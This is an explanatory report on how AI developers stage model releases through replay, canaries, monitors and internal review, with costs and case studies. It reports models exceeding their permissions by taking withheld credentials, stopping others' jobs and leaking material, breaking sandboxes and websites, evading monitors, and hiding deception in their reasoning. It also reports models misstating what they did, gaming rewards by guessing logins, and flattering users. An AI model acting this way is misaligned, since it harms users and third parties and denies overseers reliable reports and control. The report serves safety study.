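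Scoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during training could teach the model to hide misconduct, so OpenAI tries to avoid it. However, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the company accidentally did this with several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the subject of the blinded forecasts. OpenAI found no clear loss of readability but could not rule out subtler effects.

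OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a fall in deception flags may be partly due to the model concealing its deception.

Changes in how people use a model seem to matter less for small updates. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, these changes never caused an error of more than a factor of about 2.5, and Williams and colleagues think newer prefixes could reduce this error further.

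However, all the models in the study belong to one series, and the traffic spans less than eight months. The researchers caution that their results are not evidence that replay would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

The evidence also comes from one developer, which used its own graders on a filtered part of its chat traffic. No independent team appears to have repeated the study, and some accounts of it leave out its least favourable result. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), but not that it failed to beat the no-change forecast. The forum post by Williams and colleagues attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, although nine of the 13 cases came from earlier releases.

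Williams and colleagues encourage other AI companies to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. Another developer could also repeat the main experiment by registering its forecasts before a release and reporting the real rates a few weeks later, without publishing any private conversations.

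## What has staging caught, and what has it missed?

Even an accurate forecast is useful only if it changes what the developer does. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several faults in enough detail to show at what stage each was found and what the company decided.

| Case | Where the main problem came to light | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026 | Monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review | Change the training and continue |
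| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Limited internal use | Pause, add safeguards, restore access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests before release | Cancel the release |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Full release | Roll back |
| Claude serving faults, August and September 2025 | Full release | Repair the serving system |

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Early training results suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be far more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. So for 24 hours, Anthropic gave only a small group of testers access to the first usable checkpoint and kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent.

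Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They replayed a week of employees' coding prompts and ran an enlarged version of the company's automated behavioural audit. They also tested whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how well it could reason without writing anything down. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

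The model refused to steal either, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes invented steps it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and Anthropic opened the model to wider internal use on 24 February 2026.

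Internal use then produced a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped everyone's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. Another version published an employee's technical material on a public website against that person's wishes. Some versions obtained credentials Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them.

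In a later review of what went wrong, Anthropic concluded that the 24-hour check had not tested the model hard enough in long agentic tasks, the setting that worried it most. It gave three reasons. First, its automated auditor struggles to imitate very long transcripts, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them takes a large number of transcripts. Second, giving only a few testers access reduced the variety of situations the model met. Third, the short deadline encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

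A longer hold would help with the deadline but might not help with the rest. For example, clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, so even a replay of 100,000 transcripts would have had less than a 10% chance of containing one.

The replay was probably also limited because employees had written the recorded prompts for weaker models. Once they had Mythos Preview, they used it for a broader range of work than those prompts covered, often gave it more powerful access, and checked on it less often. Anthropic did not separate the replay's findings from those of the other checks, so it is unclear how much the replay contributed.

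Comparing the model with the baseline was also misleading. On every assessment that isolated the model's tendencies, all the versions in use looked safer than Opus 4.6, but the added danger came from what the model could do and what people trusted it with. Anthropic compares it to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would by leading them on harder climbs.

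Monitored internal use was the stage that caught the severe misbehaviour, though with some harm to Anthropic's own systems. A small pilot with outside partners revealed no serious incidents. Anthropic changed the training several times in response to what it saw, and it has not observed the same severe misbehaviour in the final version. It limited the release to selected partners largely because of the model's hacking ability, so that decision is not evidence that the review or the internal incidents stopped a public launch.

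### How the review has changed

Anthropic said it would repeat the review for later models, rehearse the tests on earlier checkpoints, and run more of them inside the tools employees use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review that now precedes internal use.

The process had changed by the time Anthropic approved "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company first deployed Model 2 only in a limited way, where controls were better. The review at this stage is necessarily short and consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Its evidence comes mainly from older checkpoints, which is a weakness because the latest round of training can introduce a fault, as it did in the GPT-4o update.

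Assodigitale's *Anthropic completa Model 2 ma ne limita l’uso ai soli processi interni* (2026) reports that the approval process found no evidence that Model 2 was less aligned than Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not run its full set of tests because it had no plans to release the model to the public. That reason is hard to reconcile with the experience of Mythos Preview, because Model 2 writes software, generates data and runs persistent agents inside the company, the kind of work that led to the worst earlier incidents.

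Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) confirms that the model will stay internal, but this does not show that testing stopped its release. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for keeping it internal, including that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work.

OpenAI introduced a comparable gate for GPT-6 Astra. It required an alignment evaluation that could block internal deployment, and a restricted period before employees could use the model as a coding agent.

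### Faults that the baseline shares

Comparing a candidate with its baseline can also miss a fault that both have. For example, while monitoring the training of Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026, Anthropic found that some tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. Anthropic then built new tasks with a login screen and no password. Fable 5.1 and the released Claude models all tried to guess the login details in every run, so comparing their rates would have shown no change.

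Anthropic had tested the training tasks before using them, but the older models it used for testing were not capable enough to find the loopholes. It had not retested old tasks when its methods improved. After an audit, it temporarily removed about half of its computer-use tasks from future training runs, though it still released Fable 5.1.

An outside partner found another shared fault while testing final and near-final checkpoints. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. The partner searched its earlier results and found that the previous model, Claude Fable 5, had done the same. Without that search, the fault would have looked new to Fable 5.1. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model altered nothing outside the evaluation and did not try to hide what it had done.

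Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations missed both this and the incidents it had already disclosed from tests of hacking ability. Mowshowitz notes that those incidents included three break-ins at real websites, which the company noticed only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic's automated audit still has limited coverage of very long tasks and of agents working together.

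### The model OpenAI paused and restored

OpenAI's long-running model was in limited internal use when it began to get around its restrictions in ways the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added the monitor that follows whole trajectories. It also trained the model to retain instructions over long tasks and gave users more ways to inspect and control a session. OpenAI restored limited access after replaying some of the incidents with the new safeguards in place.

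Several weeks later, in July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since the restart. This is encouraging, but it covers a short period and a restricted group of users. The replay also favoured the safeguards, because OpenAI had designed them in response to the same incidents. It shows that they can catch familiar problems better than before, but provides little evidence of how well they would catch new ones.

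The pause could not undo the leak. The model ignored instructions and publicly posted a better way to train a small language model, which was the subject of an open competition. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7. This leak did little harm, but if the post had contained a customer's data, withdrawing the model would not have recalled it.

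A day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened during a pre-release evaluation. OpenAI later said retrospective tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI exposed outsiders to more danger during testing than it would have allowed after release.

### Does iterative deployment fix the problem or hide it?

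OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. The company releases a system to a limited group, learns from what happens, improves the system and its safeguards, and then widens access. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so developers need limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause. They can also turn each failure into a test for later models. OpenAI found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use.

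Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but he objected that the changes mostly catch bad attempts without removing the model's tendency to make them. He doubts that the model broke its restrictions because it had forgotten them. He thinks it put finishing the task above its instructions and the user's obvious wishes.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts a month to get around its restrictions, and monitors stop 95% of them. If its more persistent successor makes 1,000 attempts a month and improved monitors stop 98%, the number that succeed still rises from 5 to 20.

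Mowshowitz accepts that iterative deployment can work if the developer uses each incident to find and fix the underlying problem. If the developer only patches the latest symptom, he argues, the danger grows as models get better at finding gaps. He suggests that it might sometimes be right to abandon a training run and start again, though he concedes that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar.

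The published evidence cannot settle the disagreement over this model. OpenAI said it had also trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, but it reported how well the new safeguards caught such actions, not how often the model attempted them before and after that training. Both figures are needed to tell whether the model attempts fewer unwanted actions or the safeguards catch more of them.

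OpenAI agrees with part of the criticism. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment as the main way to prevent misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. Astra's lower rate of serious flags in replay is some evidence that a new model can have fewer bad tendencies, but this is uncertain because its reasoning reveals less.

An older dispute concerns how much evidence a developer needs before it holds a model back. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had criticized an OpenAI post promoting iterative deployment. Brundage praised most of the post but objected to its history of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in progressively larger versions during 2019 after initially withholding the full model. He considered this an early example of iterative deployment rather than excessive caution. He worried that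 OpenAI was now asking for overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down.

These positions lead to different decisions when the evidence is unclear. An ambiguous warning is a reason to proceed and watch closely if release is the default, but a reason to wait if each wider stage needs its own justification.

### A cancelled release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without checking first.

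Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the candidate wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own, and was less likely to avoid effort. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task gets hard. A test that measured only completed tasks might have favoured the candidate for the same persistence that made it overstep.

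This is the clearest public example of internal tests stopping a major developer's planned release, but it is weaker evidence about any particular method. In these accounts, OpenAI gave no misbehaviour rates and did not say which tests produced the decisive results or whether traffic replay played any part.

A cancelled release has another disadvantage as evidence. The public never uses the model, so no production data can show whether the tests exaggerated the problem. OpenAI could still check the warning by running the candidate on more tasks, ideally ones its testers had not used to make the decision.

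Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the base model, look for the root cause, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This is closer to what Mowshowitz asked for than extra monitoring would be. But OpenAI will need new tests for the retrained model, which could learn to pass the old ones without becoming more honest elsewhere.

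### Why users received a sycophantic GPT-4o

Before releasing the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI ran stored tests, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small group of users. In its post-mortem, the company says some of the experts thought the model felt slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the tests looked good and the users seemed to like it, but later called this the wrong decision.

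Staging had therefore produced a warning, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The favourable numbers were therefore less independent of the training than they seemed, because a model trained to please users is likely to pass a canary release that measures whether users are pleased.

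A fixed test for sycophancy could have caught the problem, and so could traffic replay with a suitable grader. Users noticed the fault within days, so it was common enough that replay would not have needed a large sample. If the update had raised the share of sycophantic answers from, say, 2% to 5%, replaying about 600 conversations with each model would usually have detected the change. Even without a sycophancy grader, an open-ended comparison of the two models' answers might have revealed the problem.

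Once the fault was public, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, then began the full rollback. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence was qualitative and other results looked good. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later is consistent with that promise.

### Why staging missed Anthropic's serving faults

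Testing a new checkpoint in a separate sandbox would not have revealed the three overlapping bugs in Anthropic's serving systems in August and September 2025. According to the company's post-mortem, one bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted unsuitable words or characters, such as Thai or Chinese script in an English answer. The third disrupted how the software chose the next token.

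Anthropic already used canary releases for such changes, along with benchmarks and spot checks by engineers. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between types of server, which made them look like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them reproduce the faults.

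The routing error initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If the model normally failed 10% of a set of test tasks, and every misrouted request failed, the overall failure rate would rise only to about 10.7%. To detect that rise reliably, engineers would need about 28,000 results from before the change and another 28,000 from after it.

The error affected 16% of requests in its worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic. Under the same assumptions, the failure rate would then have been about 24%, and roughly 100 results from each period would have been enough to detect the fault. A canary release at the start could easily have missed it, although it was obvious a few weeks later.

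The best check would have continuously sent the same prompts to the live product and to a trusted copy of the same model, with separate results for each type of server. For the stray characters, simple code that counted characters from unexpected writing systems would have been even cheaper. Anthropic responded by adding more sensitive tests and running quality checks continuously on its production systems.

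### The cases nobody publishes

These cases cannot show what share of faults staging catches, because companies choose most of what they disclose and almost all the detailed accounts come from two companies. Developers have little reason to write about minor problems they fixed before anyone else noticed, and faults that nobody has found are also missing from these accounts.

Other restrictions also limit what companies share publicly. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic mentions two further observations by outside partners that it could not describe without the partners' approval, though it considered neither as worrying as the sandbox incident. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI kept its account of the paused model off its official social media account because it feared the story would look like self-promotion.

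Some misses are discovered only much later. In 2026, while investigating its agents' past behaviour, OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which the agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing websites, according to Engadget. Rai reports that the company expected it might find more. To estimate how well each stage works, a developer would have to publish the faults it found at every stage of every release, including uneventful releases, and add those discovered later.

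## What does staging cost in time and compute compared with direct release?

Staging can add release latency, which is the extra time before users get the new checkpoint, and answer latency, which is the extra time a user waits for each response. Engineers call both "latency". A stage can add days of release latency without slowing responses.

Offline replay doesn't slow answers to users, because they keep getting the baseline's answers while it runs. Shadow deployment doesn't slow them either if it is asynchronous, meaning that the server sends the baseline's answer without waiting for the candidate's. The candidate needs its own processors, since sharing machines with the baseline would slow answers for everyone.

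A monitor that must approve each action delays the answer. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and each check takes two seconds, the user waits almost seven minutes longer. If only five of those calls could do irreversible damage, checking just those would add ten seconds.

The type of monitor also affects how long checks take. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that running even the smallest separate guard model before the main model took more than twice as long as running the main model with a probe attached. Developers can also let the answer go ahead while a slower check runs in the background, as OpenAI sometimes does with one of its reasoning-based classifiers, according to *Exstill* (2026). A harmful action may then finish before the check does.

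OpenAI warned that its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. If the monitoring pauses an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review it, while a task running through the API stops.

### Four routes to release

The table compares four routes for the imaginary company whose assistant writes 10 million responses a day. The delays are rough estimates, and a company can combine routes.

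| Route | Added compute | Added days before full release | Users exposed during the stage | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct release | None | None | All | Any fault that users or monitors notice, but only after it reaches everyone |
| Offline replay | For 200,000 turns, 2% of a day's generation per model, plus grading | About 1–3 | None | Fairly common faults that show up in a single response |
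| Shadow deployment | 1% more generation if the company copies 1% of requests, 100% more if it copies all, plus grading | About 1–7 | None | The same faults, plus failures on new kinds of request or under live load |
| Canary release | Little extra generation, but spare servers for a rollback | From under an hour to about 7 | Usually 1–5% | Faults that depend on users' replies, real tools or long conversations |

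Shadow deployment gives the developer fresher requests than replay, but the developer has to wait for them to arrive. Anthropic used it for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, to test a system that screens Claude's conversations for dangerous requests. That was a test of a safeguard, so it doesn't show how long a developer would need to shadow a new checkpoint.

### How a canary release works

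*Use canary traffic shifting*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes running the old model on one group of servers (the blue fleet) and the new model on another (the green fleet). The system sends a share of live traffic to part of the green fleet and watches it for a waiting period, which AWS calls baking. If no alarm goes off, the system moves the rest of the traffic across and begins a final waiting period. If an alarm goes off, it automatically returns all traffic to the blue fleet.

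In the guide's example, the canary is 30% of the green fleet, and AWS allows at most 50%. The system waits ten minutes before moving the remaining traffic, then keeps the old servers for another ten minutes as a fallback. The whole process has a 30-minute limit.

Ten minutes is enough to catch a model that crashes or responds slowly, but not most misbehaviour. If 30% of the imaginary company's traffic went to the candidate for ten minutes, it would write about 21,000 responses. The flaw that affects one response in 10,000 would appear about twice, and an alarm that tracks server errors would not detect it.

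To catch behavioural faults, the company would have to grade live responses and wait longer. With the betting test described earlier, detecting a fivefold rise from 10 flags per 100,000 turns typically takes about 29,000 turns from each model. A canary with 1% of traffic would reach that number in about seven hours, but would need almost two days to detect a doubling.

A 5% canary would collect the same evidence five times as fast as a 1% canary, and about as many bad answers would reach users before the test gave a warning. The smaller canary does less harm after the warning, while people decide what to do. If they take six hours to confirm the problem, a 1% canary serves another 25,000 responses and a 5% canary serves 125,000.

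AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* also describes linear shifting, which moves traffic in several equal steps, and rolling deployment, which replaces servers in batches. A company can also move all its traffic at once and keep the old servers on standby. This exposes all users to the new model at once, as direct deployment does, but makes rollback much faster than if the old servers had been shut down.

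### What a replay would cost

No developer appears to have published the cost of a traffic replay, but current public prices allow a rough estimate. It uses these assumptions:

- **Size:** The company replays 200,000 turns.
- **Length:** Each turn has 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.
- **Grading:** Twenty separate graders each read those 5,000 tokens, then write 500 tokens of reasoning and a label. The estimate leaves out the graders' own instructions.
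- **Price:** The candidate and the graders cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives these rates for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the same rates for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Generating the responses takes 800 million input tokens, which cost $6,400, and 200 million output tokens, which cost $8,000. The total is $14,400.

Grading costs $240,000, about 17 times as much as generation, because twenty graders read every conversation. Their 20 billion input tokens cost $160,000, and their 2 billion output tokens cost $80,000.

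The company can greatly reduce the grading bill:

| How the company grades one model's responses | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty graders at the standard price | $160,000 | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Twenty graders in batches | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Twenty graders with batches and caching | $6,900 | $40,000 | $46,900 |
| One combined grader in batches | $4,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
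| Cheap filter, then twenty graders with batches and caching | $700 | $4,000 | $4,700 |

**Batching** halves the price of requests that don't need an immediate answer. Replay suits it well because no user is waiting.

Caching lets a server reuse its calculations when several requests begin with the same text. For Fable 5.2, storing the text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs 0.025 times the normal price. Having twenty graders read the same conversation therefore costs as much as 1.725 full-price readings (1.25 + 19 × 0.025). The conversation has to come before each grader's instructions so that the requests begin with the same text. Some requests in a batch may run too late to use the cache, so the saving would probably be smaller.

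**A combined grader** reads each conversation once and labels all twenty categories. The estimate includes 2,000 tokens for its output. It may miss problems that a specialised grader would catch, so the company should compare its labels with the separate graders' labels on a sample before relying on it.

**A cheap first filter** sends only suspicious responses to the expensive graders. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs one-eightieth as much as Fable 5.2 for prompts of this length, and could read all 200,000 turns in batches for about $50. The last row of the table is based on the filter sending 10% of them to the graders. Any real case the filter misses would lower the measured rate, and it might miss more of one model's faults than the other's. The company could check for missed cases by having the full set of graders read 4,000 of the responses the filter cleared, for under $1,000 per model.

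The company also has to replay the traffic through the baseline model, which doubles the cost. Generating and grading both models' responses would cost about $509,000, or about $24,000 with batching, caching and a cheap filter. With those savings, generation would cost more than grading.

At the same prices, serving 10 million responses a day costs $720,000. The cheaper replay costs about 3% of one day's service, and the more expensive one about 70%. These proportions are more informative than the dollar amounts because a developer that runs its own models doesn't pay list prices.

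The graders' reasoning could raise the estimate considerably. Williams and colleagues set their graders to reason at length, which may take much more than 500 tokens per label. At 2,000 tokens per label, output from the twenty separate graders would cost $320,000 at the standard price instead of $80,000. Checking the forecast after release by grading 700,000 real responses, roughly the number of conversations in the GPT-5.4 check, would add about $17,000 with the cheapest method.

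Agents are more expensive to replay because each task takes many steps. Anthropic's price list gives an example of a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 that costs $0.58. At that price, a replay the size of OpenAI's, with 54,218 coding tasks, would cost about $31,000 for the candidate alone. The developer would also pay for the simulated tools, the graders and the baseline.

Replaying traffic costs less when the developer can wait for the results. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI discounts background requests by 30% if they can wait up to two hours and by 40% if they can wait up to eight. A replay that generated responses in one eight-hour window and graded them in the next would take 16 hours. A developer who needed results sooner could pay double for faster processing.

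### Measured costs of probes and cascades

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both measured the compute saved by cascades, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes selected cases to one that needs more. Both companies built these systems to stop people misusing their models, so the compute figures are a better guide to staging than the accuracy figures.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that monitoring every conversation with an equally capable language model could double the cost of the service. Their probes performed about as well as a language model classifier at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

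Combining the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost.

In their tests, a simple probe trained on short prompts missed about 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Training another kind of probe on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much. A better design, trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts. Developers who plan to use probes on long agent trajectories should therefore test them on trajectories of that length.

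At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost of screening for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their earlier cascade used a small language model to check all traffic and a model three times as expensive to check about 10% of it. If the small model costs 1 unit, the cascade costs:

1 + (0.10 × 3) = 1.3

The small model accounts for 77% of this, so there is little to gain from improving the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small model with a probe, which costs almost nothing, and the probe passed on 5.5% of traffic:

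0 + (0.055 × 3) = 0.165

The new cascade therefore uses about one-eighth as much compute, matching the reported saving. The whole system needed 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. An early version of those classifiers had added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Exstill* reports a later Anthropic estimate of about 1%.

A probe is this cheap only if the model has already computed the activations, as the candidate does when it writes its responses during replay. But comparing two models on the same finished response requires an extra pass over the text by at least one model that did not write it. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) makes the same point about probes that read another model's transcripts, which lose their usual cost advantage. For 200,000 turns of 5,000 tokens, an extra pass would cost $8,000 at the standard price assumed above.

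Monitoring agents for misalignment is more expensive than these cascades. When OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, it said the monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models being watched, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also monitors all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra's customers, at "significant compute cost". At 20% of its serving costs, monitoring would cost the imaginary company $144,000 a day, six times the cost of the cheaper replay. For a company that releases a checkpoint every few weeks, replay would be a small part of the safety budget.

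### How long do developers test?

Developers rarely publish how long their own tests take. More is known about how long outside testers get. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, compiles these periods from public documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 7 days with a checkpoint of GPT-4.5, according to OpenAI's system card. It had three weeks for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to its own reports. The UK government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card.

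Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, which is longer than any of the periods above. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

These periods don't measure how much testing delays a release, because outside testers often work while the developer finishes other preparations. The testing also covers dangerous abilities and deception more than ordinary misbehaviour. Replay can be faster, since it was only one part of Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview.

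Some reports suggest that testing periods have become much shorter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 but gave testers only days for o3. This may overstate the contrast, because OpenAI's system card lists 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini. Some testers in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also describe having days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model and reach its usage limit before finishing a thorough test. More computing power for testers could therefore be as useful as a later release date.

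### When is staging worth the cost?

A developer can compare the cost of staging with the loss it expects to avoid:

avoided loss = p × s × n × T × h

Here p is the chance that the candidate has a serious fault, and s is the share of such faults that staging catches. If a faulty candidate is released, n is the number of faulty responses that would reach users each day, T is the number of days until rollback, and h is the average cost of one faulty response. Both cases below use invented values.

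**A case where staging pays.** The imaginary assistant's candidate may have the file-checking flaw, which produces 1,000 false claims a day. Each claim costs users and the company $100 on average, because people act on it. The fault is hard to notice, so rollback comes after ten days. If the chance of such a fault is 10% and replay catches 70% of them:

0.10 × 0.70 × 1,000 × 10 × $100 = $70,000

The replay costs $24,000, and the company loses another $10,000 by releasing a better model a day late. Staging therefore saves $36,000 on average. It would break even if the chance of a fault were about 5%.

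**A case where it does not.** The same company runs a service that suggests lines of code 10 million times a day and gets a new checkpoint every five hours. A faulty checkpoint raises the share of bad suggestions from 1% to 2%, which adds 100,000 a day. Programmers see each suggestion and reject the bad ones, at a cost of about $1 in lost time. The next checkpoint removes the fault, so T is five hours, or about 0.21 days:

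0.10 × 0.70 × 100,000 × 0.21 × $1 ≈ $1,500

This is much less than the $34,000 cost of the replay and the delay. A smaller replay would cost around $300, because about 2,400 turns from each model are usually enough to tell 1% from 2%. But if each day of delay still costs $10,000, waiting for the result costs more than the fault. The company could instead release the checkpoint immediately, run the replay at the same time, and roll back if the replay shows a problem.

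The two results differ mainly because of how soon somebody notices the fault and how much harm it does before then. The least certain value is s, because nobody has published the share of faults that any stage catches. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If 5% of good candidates triggered a week-long investigation, the delay would cost an average of about $3,200 per release in the first case.

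### The argument over speed

Competition is the most obvious reason to shorten testing. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. A company that tests for a month while its rivals test for a week may lose customers, and its longer testing does little to protect those who switch to a less tested model.

Delay also slows work inside the company, because employees use new models to write code and do research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments on 7 August 2026, the computing power for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%. These restrictions concerned the security of training, but a pause during staging could similarly free some computing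 power for other projects.

Staging also leaves users with the old model's faults for longer. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding systems when given a very difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The tests ran without the safeguards that protect the public product, so the figure overstates the danger to ordinary users. Still, Sol remained the main alternative for as long as OpenAI held Astra back. OpenAI judged the delay worthwhile because Astra was far better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and its safeguards weren't ready.

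Given this trade-off, urgent repairs should probably go through shorter testing than large upgrades. If a small update stops the baseline from deleting files, a quick replay and a short canary may be safer than a week of testing, though the developer should still check for side effects.

Staging can avoid the need to withdraw a model after release, when users may have built their work around it. A rollback can upset them even if it goes smoothly, and it takes time. Rolling back the sycophantic GPT-4o update took about a day.

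A rollback can't undo a leak of private data or, without a backup, restore deleted files. For faults like these, a short T prevents less damage than the formula suggests, because most of it may happen in the first few minutes. A canary reduces the number of people at risk, but one leak from a canary can be as serious as one from a full release. Agents that can take irreversible actions therefore justify more testing before any outsider uses them.

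Companies may also set h too low, because much of the harm can fall on people who have no say in the release date. Hugging Face, for example, was not a party to the OpenAI test that led to a break-in to its systems. A developer that counts only its own losses will stage less than it would if it also had to pay for other people's losses.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the most important barrier, because a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. If so, a week of testing just before launch would come too late for the most dangerous faults, and would be more useful before employees get access or before the next stage of training begins.
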